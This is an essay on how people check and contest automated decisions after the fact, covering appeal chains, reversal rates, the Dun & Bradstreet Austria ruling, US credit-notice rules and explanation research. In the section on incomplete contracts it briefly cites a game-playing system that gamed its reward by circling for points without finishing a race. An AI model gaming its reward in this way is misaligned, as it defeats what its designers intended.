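# How users can check algorithmic decisions after they are made: explanation, appeal and feedback

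## How users can check an algorithm after it has acted

Ex post governance means checking and correcting an automated system after it has acted. For example, a bank might review a loan refusal after the applicant finds out that its software used an old salary. Ex ante governance takes place before a system makes any decisions about people, such as when developers test it or a regulator approves it.

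Courts, regulators and journalists all check algorithmic decisions after they are made, but much of this work begins with users. Users here are anyone who uses a system or is subject to its decisions. A decision subject is the person a system makes a decision about, such as a loan applicant, whether or not she knows that software scored her. The operator is the company or agency that runs the system and is accountable for its decisions.

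Testing an algorithm before release and checking its decisions afterwards catch different mistakes. Testing can estimate how often the algorithm errs on the cases the testers thought to include, but it cannot show whether a particular applicant was wrongly refused. Later checks examine decisions about actual people, so any harm from a mistake has already happened, and if nobody can undo it, even a good appeal process is a poor substitute for testing.

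*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) recommends involving affected people from the design stage onwards, partly because they give developers information that improves the algorithm. At the design stage, though, they have no decision to object to and can only predict what will go wrong. The appeal process also needs work in advance. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on government AI, recommends stress-testing appeal features with real-world scenarios before deployment. It also recommends that agencies write those features into their contracts with suppliers and stop contractors from using trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge.

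### From one decision to a changed system

An objection passes through a chain of seven steps before it changes a system:

1. **Decision.** The system produces an outcome for a person, such as the refusal of a loan.
2. **Notice.** The person learns of the decision, and ideally learns that software had a part in it.
3. **Interpretation.** The person forms an account of what the system decided, why, and whether it was right.
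4. **Feedback.** The person sends a response that reaches the operator or an overseer. It may be an appeal, a complaint, a report, a rating or a changed setting.
5. **Review.** Someone reconsiders the decision. Human review, in the strict sense, requires a person with the authority, information and time to change it.
6. **Case correction.** The operator fixes that one person's decision.
7. **System correction.** The operator changes the rule or model that produced it.

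The early steps often fail. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) lists insufficient notice, opaque explanations and unclear appeal pathways as persistent barriers, so a person can drop out before any reviewer sees the case. Feedback also has more than one aim. A person who contests a decision argues that it was wrong and that the operator should reverse it. An applicant who pays off a credit card and applies again is instead seeking recourse, a better decision next time.

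*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides the middle of this chain more finely, into six steps for contesting a decision. A person discovers a harmful decision, may request an explanation, and considers whether a challenge is warranted. The person then argues for a change, the system's side may answer with a justification, and someone resolves the argument. Diakopoulos calls this an idealized process. It presumes that the person objecting has the power to demand an explanation and get one.

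His distinction between explanation and justification gives users two ways to challenge a decision. Suppose a bank declines a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debt is too high relative to her income. The justification is the norm behind the decision: lending above the threshold would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy and expose her to debt she could not afford. She can challenge the explanation by showing that the bank has her income wrong, or the justification by arguing that a fair-lending norm should override the policy. Correcting her income changes only her file, whereas a successful argument about the norm gives the bank a reason to reconsider everyone the threshold excluded, though it may not oblige the bank to do so.

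Organisations sometimes correct individual cases without correcting the system, or change the system before individual cases are resolved. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 real disputes over AI systems. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. The state reinstated benefits and granted back pay but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm, which it abandoned only after lawsuits and public outcry. By contrast, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to chats after media scrutiny and regulatory pressure, before any individual lawsuit against it had ended.

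Even a court order to correct a system may not be fully carried out for years. In Idaho, the state claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The plaintiffs stopped attacking the formula's logic and argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. That argument won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, which the state had still not fully implemented in 2026. In Britain, by contrast, the authorities corrected grades and withdrew the 2020 school-exam algorithm within the year. Pi and colleagues attribute this speed to tangible harm, a clear culprit and a cheap, readily available alternative.

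Operators rarely just concede when challenged, and the same 43 cases show six ways they resist: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who may complain and where, defending the algorithm, withholding information, and conceding slowly or in part. Air Canada denied responsibility after its chatbot misled a passenger about fares, claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The cases come from academic studies, news coverage and an incident database, so they lean towards famous disputes. They show what can happen to a challenge but are poor evidence of how often it does.

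Users who go to court also face obstacles to proving their case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that these obstacles often determine whether a claim can proceed, because access to the system, technical expertise and money are so unevenly distributed. Many of the cases it examines ended before trial.

### Why anyone relies on users

Despite these many ways to fail, an operator or regulator might still depend on users, partly because nobody can write complete rules in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this point from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side receives for every action in every possible state of the world, which real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete until a hurricane destroys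 the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Some gaps in contracts arise because the parties can't foresee every situation, because drafting is costly, or because a court couldn't observe or verify the relevant fact. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting an adjudicator with better information to fill it if a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in reward functions, the numerical scores that rate a learning system's actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. A lending threshold or a content policy is cruder than a reward function, but the people who write it face the same difficulty because they must do so before seeing the cases it will apply to.

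The argument establishes that there will be gaps, but showing that users should fill them requires a further claim about information. The loan applicant knows that she repaid a debt last month or that the bank has confused her with someone else, and the operator may have no record of either. An adjudicator who reviews the decision later has better information largely because someone like her supplied it. But she usually can't see other people's cases, so she can say that the decision about her was wrong without knowing whether the mistake is a one-off.

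Relying on complaints can also make oversight less expensive. Congress can supervise government agencies by "police patrols", actively inspecting what they do, or it can wait for "fire alarms", complaints from people and groups whom the agencies have affected. These terms, now standard in political science, come from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, explain that with fire alarms the overseer spends little or nothing on finding the problem, because someone else has already found it. An overseer can therefore wait for alarms and still provide real oversight, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better in the first place. The same reasoning applies to a regulator with thousands of automated systems to watch, or to an operator with millions of decisions. However, some of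 the saving comes from shifting the work of inspection to the people who were harmed.

Alarms are also a biased source of information about errors. Cameron and Gordon discuss a model by Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it grants one, deserved or not, as students do with grades. An operator that learns only from appeals will therefore hear about wrongful refusals but almost nothing about wrongful approvals, and the easiest way to reduce complaints is to approve more people. Overseers also learn to ignore people who raise the alarm over every marginal case.

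Overseers respond to some complaints more than others. *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, a conference paper that draws on 13 million public comments on proposed US regulations, finds that members of Congress are more likely to criticize an agency publicly, seek information from it or summon its officials when large numbers of people or interest groups from their own districts object. A strong complaint from one person may therefore get less attention than a weak one that many people support.

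Complaining is only one response to bad treatment. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (complaining in the hope of improvement). When a customer leaves a bank, the bank may never learn what went wrong. Complaining conveys more information but takes more effort. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman tested Hirschman's idea on tweets to major US airlines in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017). The volume of tweets rose when punctuality got worse, especially in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets.

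That is mildly encouraging for people who deal with a dominant platform, but it is less clear that it helps someone whose benefits a public agency has cut. She can't go elsewhere, so she can only complain, and the agency has no future sales to protect by answering her. Whether it responds will depend more on her legal rights and on who oversees the agency.

### Where a user's interpretation comes from

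A user has to think something is wrong before she complains, and she may get that idea from the operator's reasons or from her own theory of how the system works. A specific reason, such as "your debts exceed 40% of your income", is useful because she can compare it with what she knows. When the operator gives no reason, or a vague one such as "you did not meet our criteria", she relies on her own theory.

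Lomborg and Kapsch (2019), in *Decoding algorithms*, studied such theories through interviews with 16 people in Denmark. They borrowed the word "decoding" from Stuart Hall's work on television. In Hall's account, producers put an intended meaning into a programme, and viewers use their own knowledge and values to reconstruct a meaning, which is sometimes quite different. Users of algorithms also have to fill gaps, although an algorithm is not a message in Hall's sense. The interviewers expected people to find algorithms hard to discuss in the abstract, so they brought printed logos and screenshots as prompts.

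Respondents learned about algorithms from their work, from using them, or from friends and the media. A warehouse worker noticed that Google Maps suggested his home address and guessed that it recorded where he spent his time. An anthropologist learned how Tinder matches people from a television programme. Two respondents, both over 65, seemed unaware that algorithms shaped what they saw.

The most important finding for ex post governance is that people tended to stop noticing algorithms that worked smoothly, and noticed them again when the algorithms surprised them or put them in the wrong category. The same anthropologist, who was 54 and had been playing a lot of online bridge, began to see advertisements about retirement savings and called them "an assault on my identity". She could compare the advertisements with what she knew about herself. A wrongly refused loan is harder to notice,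 because it can look exactly like a correct refusal to the applicant.

Respondents who knew more about algorithms were not more critical of them, either. Those who worked with algorithms tended to value their efficiency, and acceptance was common across the whole group. But the sample was small and came from a well-educated country with high trust in institutions, and respondents mostly discussed streaming, social media and advertising, where mistakes usually matter little. The findings are therefore weak evidence that explanations leave people passive when they lose money or care. Still, the study casts doubt on whether information alone will lead people to object.

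Lomborg and Kapsch studied what people believed and did not set out to check those beliefs against the systems' code. A user's theory may not need to be accurate for an appeal, because she can be quite wrong about how a system works and still be right that it misjudged her. A user can also understand a system fairly well and give it false information. One respondent, Jesse, wanted to promote veganism and flagged as violent or illegal every Facebook post that showed meat. Jesse's theory that enough flags would make a person or an algorithm look at the posts was plausible, but the reports were false, and an operator that counted them as evidence of violent content would be misled.

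### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Sociologists of law described this sort of attrition before automated decisions were common. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path to a dispute into naming (recognizing an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of those that don't drop out in the early stages. For example, shipyard workers with asbestosis did not make claims while they assumed that anyone who installed insulation for ten years would end up short of breath.

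Appeals can leave most wrong decisions uncorrected because cases are lost at each step. Suppose a system makes 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. The operator notifies 90% of the people wrongly treated, half of those notified recognize the error, a fifth of those appeal, and review corrects 80% of the appealed decisions. Appeals would then correct 720 of the 10,000 wrong decisions.

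| Step | Wrongly treated people still in the chain | Lost at this step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decision | 10,000 | – |
| Receives notice | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Recognizes the error | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Appeals | 900 | 3,600 |
| Obtains a correction | 720 | 180 |

The process fixes 7.2% of the errors, or 720, even though the reviewers are right four times out of five. Perfect reviewers would raise the total only to 900. Doubling the share of notified people who recognize the error would raise it to 1,440 if nothing else changed. Felstiner and colleagues similarly worried that reforms such as small claims courts and waived court fees come late in the process, so they help people who have already got that far and might widen the gap between them and everyone else.

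Some of the 90,000 people whom the system treated correctly will also appeal, out of hope or honest disagreement. If 1% of them appeal and 5% of those appeals succeed, that adds 900 appeals and 45 reversals. The operator has then received 1,800 appeals and reversed 765 decisions. Its reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that it overturns, is 42.5%, even though its error rate is 10%.

In general terms:

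reversal rate = (e·p·c + (1 − e)·q·w) / (e·p + (1 − e)·q)

Here e is the error rate (0.10 in the example). Among wrongly treated people, p is the share who appeal (0.09) and c is the share of those appeals that succeed (0.80). Among rightly treated people, the corresponding shares are q (0.01) and w (0.05). Only e describes the accuracy of the original decisions. The other four depend on who appeals and how reviewers behave.

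The reversal rate can therefore change even if the system does not. If 5% of the people treated correctly appealed instead of 1%, there would be 5,400 appeals and 945 reversals, and the rate would fall to 17.5%. An operator could present this drop as progress, although the system would still make the same 10,000 errors and the appeals process would still correct 720 of them.

Two quite different systems can also have the same reversal rate. Suppose a system makes 200,000 adverse decisions and 10,000 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 900 wrongly treated and 900 rightly treated people appeal, and the reviewers are as accurate as before, the operator again reports 1,800 appeals, 765 reversals and a reversal rate of 42.5%. The appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, would be 0.9% instead of 1.8%. But a low appeal rate doesn't prove accuracy either, because people may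 never have learned of the decision or may have given up.

A high reversal rate is still useful information. If the reviewers are competent, 765 reversals mean that the system made several hundred real mistakes, and someone should check whether they share a cause. Individual reports can also support statistical conclusions about a whole system, given enough information about who reports and who doesn't. But to measure the error rate, an operator has to draw a random sample from all 100,000 adverse decisions, including the 98,200 that nobody appealed, and carefully decide those cases again. In the first example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 errors.

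## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

People who don't know why a system refused them can rarely tell whether the refusal was right. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. Her dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on what a company has to tell people about an automated decision.

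### Winning in court and still having no answer

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under Article 15, people subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency's explanation did not enable her to understand how her score had come about.

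That judgment became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused on the ground that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the data about CK, the formula, the value each factor had received in her case, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

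The information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The information therefore didn't explain why the operator refused her. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the right to information includes some way of verifying it, since a company could otherwise supply false information. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory.

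### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court of Justice reasoned that the right to an explanation supports the GDPR right to contest a fully automated decision, because people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The agency therefore had to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to CK's data, however complex the calculation was. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the agency had used.

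A bare formula fails this standard. If the agency had sent CK an equation with forty coefficients, she would have had an exact account of the calculation but still might not have known whether her age or her address had counted against her. A detailed description of every computational step fails for the same reason. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a simpler explanation, stating the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. An example would be "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years". Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

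The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK could check the data under her general right of access, which also covers a credit profile that the agency generated about her. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her, it had to explain the difference. This gives her substantial information, though not necessarily enough to recalculate the score herself.

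If a company claims that the information she wants is a trade secret, it has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she can see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In the EU a judge can examine the material and test the claim of secrecy, whereas the plaintiffs in Idaho had to find a way around their state's claim.

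### The American route: short reasons and a file to check

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes of this requirement. Lenders who must explain their refusals should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who read the reasons can improve their applications or correct errors.

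The notices can be very short. A lender must disclose its principal reasons, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the official interpretation of the rules, does not require a particular number of them. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, quotes the main limits in its guide for lenders, *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

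An explanation with so little detail is useful because the applicant can check the file behind it. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute anything false. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it cannot verify.

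Mistakes in these files are common. In a national study published by the Federal Trade Commission in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports from the three large bureaus. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, and 21% got a bureau to change something after a dispute. For about 5%, the correction moved them into a better risk category. These figures are old. A researcher also helped the participants read their files, so someone with only a refusal notice would probably find fewer errors.

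A notice can also lead the applicant to check the wrong part of the file. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to disclose. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the gap between their risk scores among the factors. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the score across all the orders.

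Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. A late payment adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history gets all 4 points in the half of the orders where it comes after high credit use, and none in the other half, so its average is 2. High credit use also averages 2, for the same reason.

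| Factor | Points the method assigns | Points removed by correcting this factor alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name the late payment and the inquiries. If the bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry, although correcting it would help her more than correcting either named factor. A what-if statement of the kind the Court of Justice suggested could have pointed her to the error. But when either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, what-if statements that change one factor at a time miss both, because correcting only one changes nothing.

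One remedy is to disclose more. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of denied requests, using language models in place of human readers. It recommends that explanations of benefit decisions name every reason or say that more than one applies. An applicant who is told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, apply again and be refused again.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, but federal regulators have withdrawn some of the guidance on that duty. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. They include a 2022 circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons for refusals however complex their models are. The agency also withdrew a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms for refusal notices and a 2022 circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a disputed credit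 file. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the underlying statute and its official interpretation still require accurate reasons.

A new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the Act no longer covers disparate impact, meaning neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule kept the notices and the ban on intentional discrimination. An applicant can therefore still learn that length of residence counted against her, but under this rule she can't challenge the criterion merely because it excludes far more people from one ethnic group than from another.

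### Do people understand what they are told?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, used a sample credit decision with conditions such as "savings_account <= 0.33", which few customers could compare with their bank statement. A general description of a model may not show which factor decided a particular case. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that a credit model might give income half of the weight overall even though credit history decided the case in question.

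Although what-if statements (counterfactual explanations) look easier, the evidence on them is mixed. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications with help from an AI system, and counterfactual explanations generally reduced their understanding of the information on their screens. The result may not apply to a customer like CK, because the participants were judging other people's applications. Someone who has just been refused knows her own circumstances and has more reason to concentrate.

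The way an explanation is presented also matters. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. All saw the same flowchart, in which a fictional job-seeker called Hannah receives a score. Ten read comments on it, ten heard a researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All 30 then judged whether decisions about other job-seekers were fair and explained in their own words how the algorithm would handle a case.

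Everyone could give at least a basic opinion on fairness, but the group with the written version had more difficulties, and more serious ones. One car mechanic in that group called a classification fair because he was "of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who had talked the algorithm through with the researcher, accepted that a job-seeker's chances were low but argued that the score was too low. He found the employee's decision even less fair than the algorithm's. With ten people in each group, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a concern because companies will mostly satisfy the right to an explanation by sending a letter. Participants with less education also forgot more of the explanation, so letters may help least the people who already find it hardest to object.

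More transparency can even make a surprising result look more credible. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a meter that rated how positive or negative writing was. After a first study with 12 students, they asked 41 people online to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Twenty-three saw only the overall reading, and the other 18 also saw each word highlighted according to its effect on the reading.

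Among people who saw only the overall reading, the more it differed from their own view of their text, the less accurate they rated the meter (a correlation of −0.90). Among people who saw the highlighting, this relationship almost disappeared (−0.18). The highlighting reassured people who had been surprised by their reading, but it unsettled people whose reading was correct, because they now noticed the meter's mistakes with single words. One participant saw that the meter had counted "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled", but still concluded that it had done a good job overall.

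The people with a reason to complain became less doubtful, which is the opposite of what anyone hoping that explanations will prompt objections would want. But the reading had no consequences for the participants, and Springer and Whittaker measured opinions of accuracy rather than willingness to appeal. A person who has lost a contract or a loan may be harder to reassure.

What people can do once they understand a decision also matters. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions the participants would take in response to information from an AI system. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose can phone the pharmacist and prescribe a different dose. CK could not overrule the credit agency, so an explanation was useful to her only if someone else would act on her objection.

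### Why a company might owe an explanation at all

The Court of Justice was interpreting a statute, but philosophers have asked whether people would be entitled to explanations even without one. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. People need to know an institution's rules in order to plan, and how it applied them in order to object to mistakes or unfair treatment. The words "equal weighting" did not give CK enough information to do either. The argument does not depend on whether CK had agreed to the credit check.

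Kim and Routledge start from informed consent in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. Informed consent normally means that one party agrees to let another do something based on an explanation given beforehand. With machine learning, the company often can't say in advance which data the system will use or what it will infer from them, so the user's consent is incomplete when she gives it.

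Kim and Routledge argue that consent can still be valid if it works as an assurance of trust. When a company asks for consent, it invites the user to rely on it in situations that neither can foresee, as someone does when making a promise. Kim and Routledge think this invitation is reasonable only if the company is prepared to answer for what happens later, and that nothing else can give users the assurance that this readiness to explain does. They conclude that people whom a decision has harmed or wronged have a right to an account of what happened and why, and that other users have a right to an update on how the company has used their data, so that they can decide whether to leave.

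Their example is a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it did not base decisions on gender. Even if that was true, she might still not know which facts about her had led to the lower limit.

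This argument depends heavily on the claim that only explanation can give people grounds for trust, which is open to doubt because independent audits or guaranteed compensation might do so too. The argument also covers fewer cases than Vredenburgh's. Kim and Routledge accept that the right is much less justified where a company doesn't need consent, and the GDPR allows some automated decisions without consent, for instance when they are necessary for a contract. For someone like CK, who was dealing with a phone company and was scored by a credit agency, self-advocacy is the safer basis for a right to an explanation.

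### Does an explanation leave people more dependent?

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that such explanations empower people as much as their defenders hope. In *Beyond Transparency*, which is about governments, she accepts that a correct what-if statement helps people get what they want. But they have to take it on authority, without seeing why the change would work or why officials chose this suggestion over others. If the stakes are high, they have little choice but to comply. Pamuk imagines parents who learn from a child-protection algorithm that they must move house or start mental health treatment to keep their child. This information helps them reach their goal, but it also gives the state power over how they live.

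With fuller disclosure, most people depend instead on experts to interpret it, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the algorithm it uses to screen reports of child mistreatment. Researchers who studied it reached conflicting conclusions about racial bias, and no public process resolved the dispute for the families concerned.

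Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system in public. They would have to explain its purpose, which errors they chose to tolerate, and who gains and loses from it. Her best example is the algorithm that assigned British exam grades in 2020, when almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools would have learned from what-if explanations that they needed to work harder. The useful information was that the government had set out to limit grade inflation and that the method had hurt those schools most.

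Pamuk's worry about obedience seems to apply mainly to recourse, where people change their lives to satisfy a model. CK wanted to find out whether the agency had judged her on correct information, not how to become a more attractive customer. A reason she can compare with her own records helps her do that, even if she never understands the model. Pamuk herself accepts that transparency may make decisions easier to contest.

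Even if the agency had publicly justified the system, defending its aims and error rates at length, CK would still not have known why someone with a very good score had failed the check. Pamuk's proposal also relies on legislative scrutiny, public hearings and pressure on officials, which are harder to apply to a private credit agency.

Pamuk's point about experts is harder to answer, since CK needed a regulator, several courts and a court-appointed specialist, and the experiments suggest that many people would struggle with a written explanation alone. But a specialist who reports to a judge is in a different position from a consultant who works for the vendor, and the court appointed this one because CK had a legal right to an explanation. Pamuk is plainly right that explaining one refusal does not settle whether a phone company should run credit checks for a €10 contract.

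## When an explanation gives grounds to overturn a loan refusal

An applicant who gets an explanation, as CK spent years trying to do, must still show that the refusal was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) work out formally what evidence would show this. They conclude that the usual kinds of explanation do not provide it, even when the explanation looks absurd.

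In one of their own examples, they trained a model on a data set of 1,000 German loan applicants, and it refused someone who had asked for 1,344 marks. They then searched for the smallest change to a single entry in the application that would have led to approval. The result looks absurd, because the model would have approved a larger loan of 1,382 marks. We will call this applicant Anna. The two amounts are real, but the other details about her below are fictional.

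Anna could apply again for 1,382 marks. That would be poor recourse, because it would change the decision without making her more likely to repay. If she contests the refusal instead, she claims that she would have repaid the loan she first asked for.

### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions about the same person, writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The *normatively correct* decision is the one the bank would make if it could see the future. Let y(i) be 1 if applicant i would repay the loan and 0 if not. Then:

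d\*(i) = y(i)

Since the bank can't see the future, it works from x, a list of facts such as income and existing debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those facts repays, and let τ (tau) be the threshold that this probability has to exceed. The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the one that the facts support, is:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

The bank doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and its own record of the facts, x̃, and either may be wrong. The *actual* decision is:

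d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Suppose the bank lends whenever the probability of repayment is above 0.5, although most banks would require a much higher one. Of every 100 people with the same facts as Anna, 60 repay, but the model estimates her probability at 0.45 and the bank refuses her. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but if Anna would have lost her job and defaulted, it is normatively correct by luck.

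Here, "normative" refers to the principle that the bank has adopted, which is to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues do not assume that this principle is just.

They use these definitions to separate four levels of contestability. The higher the level Anna can establish, the stronger her grounds for reversal.

| Level | What Anna would establish | Evidence that bears on it |
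|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts support approval | Wrong input data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone very similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that clashes with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone very similar | A LIME result that clashes with a sound intuition |

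"Someone very similar" can be an imaginary applicant, as long as her facts differ from Anna's by less than some chosen distance. If the bank's records are accurate, a wrong decision about Anna implies a wrong decision about at least one applicant within that distance, and a wrong decision implies a wrong estimate. Explanations prove so little because a wrong estimate doesn't imply a wrong decision, and a wrong decision about a similar applicant doesn't imply a wrong decision about Anna.

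### Why an absurd explanation proves so little

Many researchers have hoped that people could spot errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this hope under the favourable assumption that the common sense is correct.

The statement about 1,382 marks is a counterfactual explanation. It conflicts with the intuition that the bank should treat nearly identical applicants alike. If that intuition is sound here, the two applications deserve the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them, though it could be the one it approved.

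Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with an invented example in which a single number, x, describes an applicant's finances. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the applicant's true probability of repaying. The bank's threshold is 0.5, so it should refuse everyone below that. But its model estimates the probability as 2x for anyone below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else. Suppose Anna's x is 0.20, and the counterfactual describes an applicant at 0.26.

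| | Anna | Similar applicant |
|---|---:|---:|
| x | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True probability of repaying | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Correct decision | refuse | refuse |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Actual decision | refuse | approve |

Anna can rightly object that a difference of 0.06 should not matter, but both applicants should have been refused. The model's mistake was to approve the other applicant, so correcting it would not get Anna the loan. A small difference can also justify different decisions. A bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan.

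LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) estimates whether each fact raises or lowers the model's prediction near a particular case. It generates many slightly altered copies of Anna's application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In the real case, the weight on the loan amount was positive, so asking for more money made approval more likely. Anna would expect the opposite, since a larger loan is normally harder to repay.

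If she is right, and the weighted sum follows the model closely enough, at least one of the model's estimates for cases similar to hers must be wrong. But a wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the model put her chance of repaying at 0.30 for one loan and 0.31 for a slightly larger one. At least one of those estimates would be wrong, yet the bank might be right to refuse both loans. LIME therefore reaches only the lowest level in the table.

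An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues took one from a simpler model of the same German data. Its conditions were a low current account balance and a loan lasting more than 31 months. The model refused all 83 people in its training data who met both conditions.

Suppose Anna also meets the anchor's conditions, but believes that strong enough savings should lead to approval anyway. Ten of the 83 met the savings rule that Freiesleben and colleagues used for this example. If the rule is sound, the model was wrong about all ten. But if Anna's own savings are modest, she isn't one of them and can't conclude anything certain about her refusal from theirs. If she did meet the rule, she wouldn't need the anchor, because the rule would already contradict her refusal.

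Anna's case does not show how often good models produce explanations as odd as hers. The model that refused her classified 68% of applicants correctly. Approving everyone would have been correct 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 people in the data were good risks. No bank should use such a model, though the proofs do not depend on it.

A clash like this is more useful for correcting the system than for correcting Anna's case. Once she points out that the model approves a loan of 1,382 marks but refuses one of 1,344, the bank knows the model is probably treating some applicants wrongly. The bank can then investigate which ones, even if Anna turns out not to be among them.

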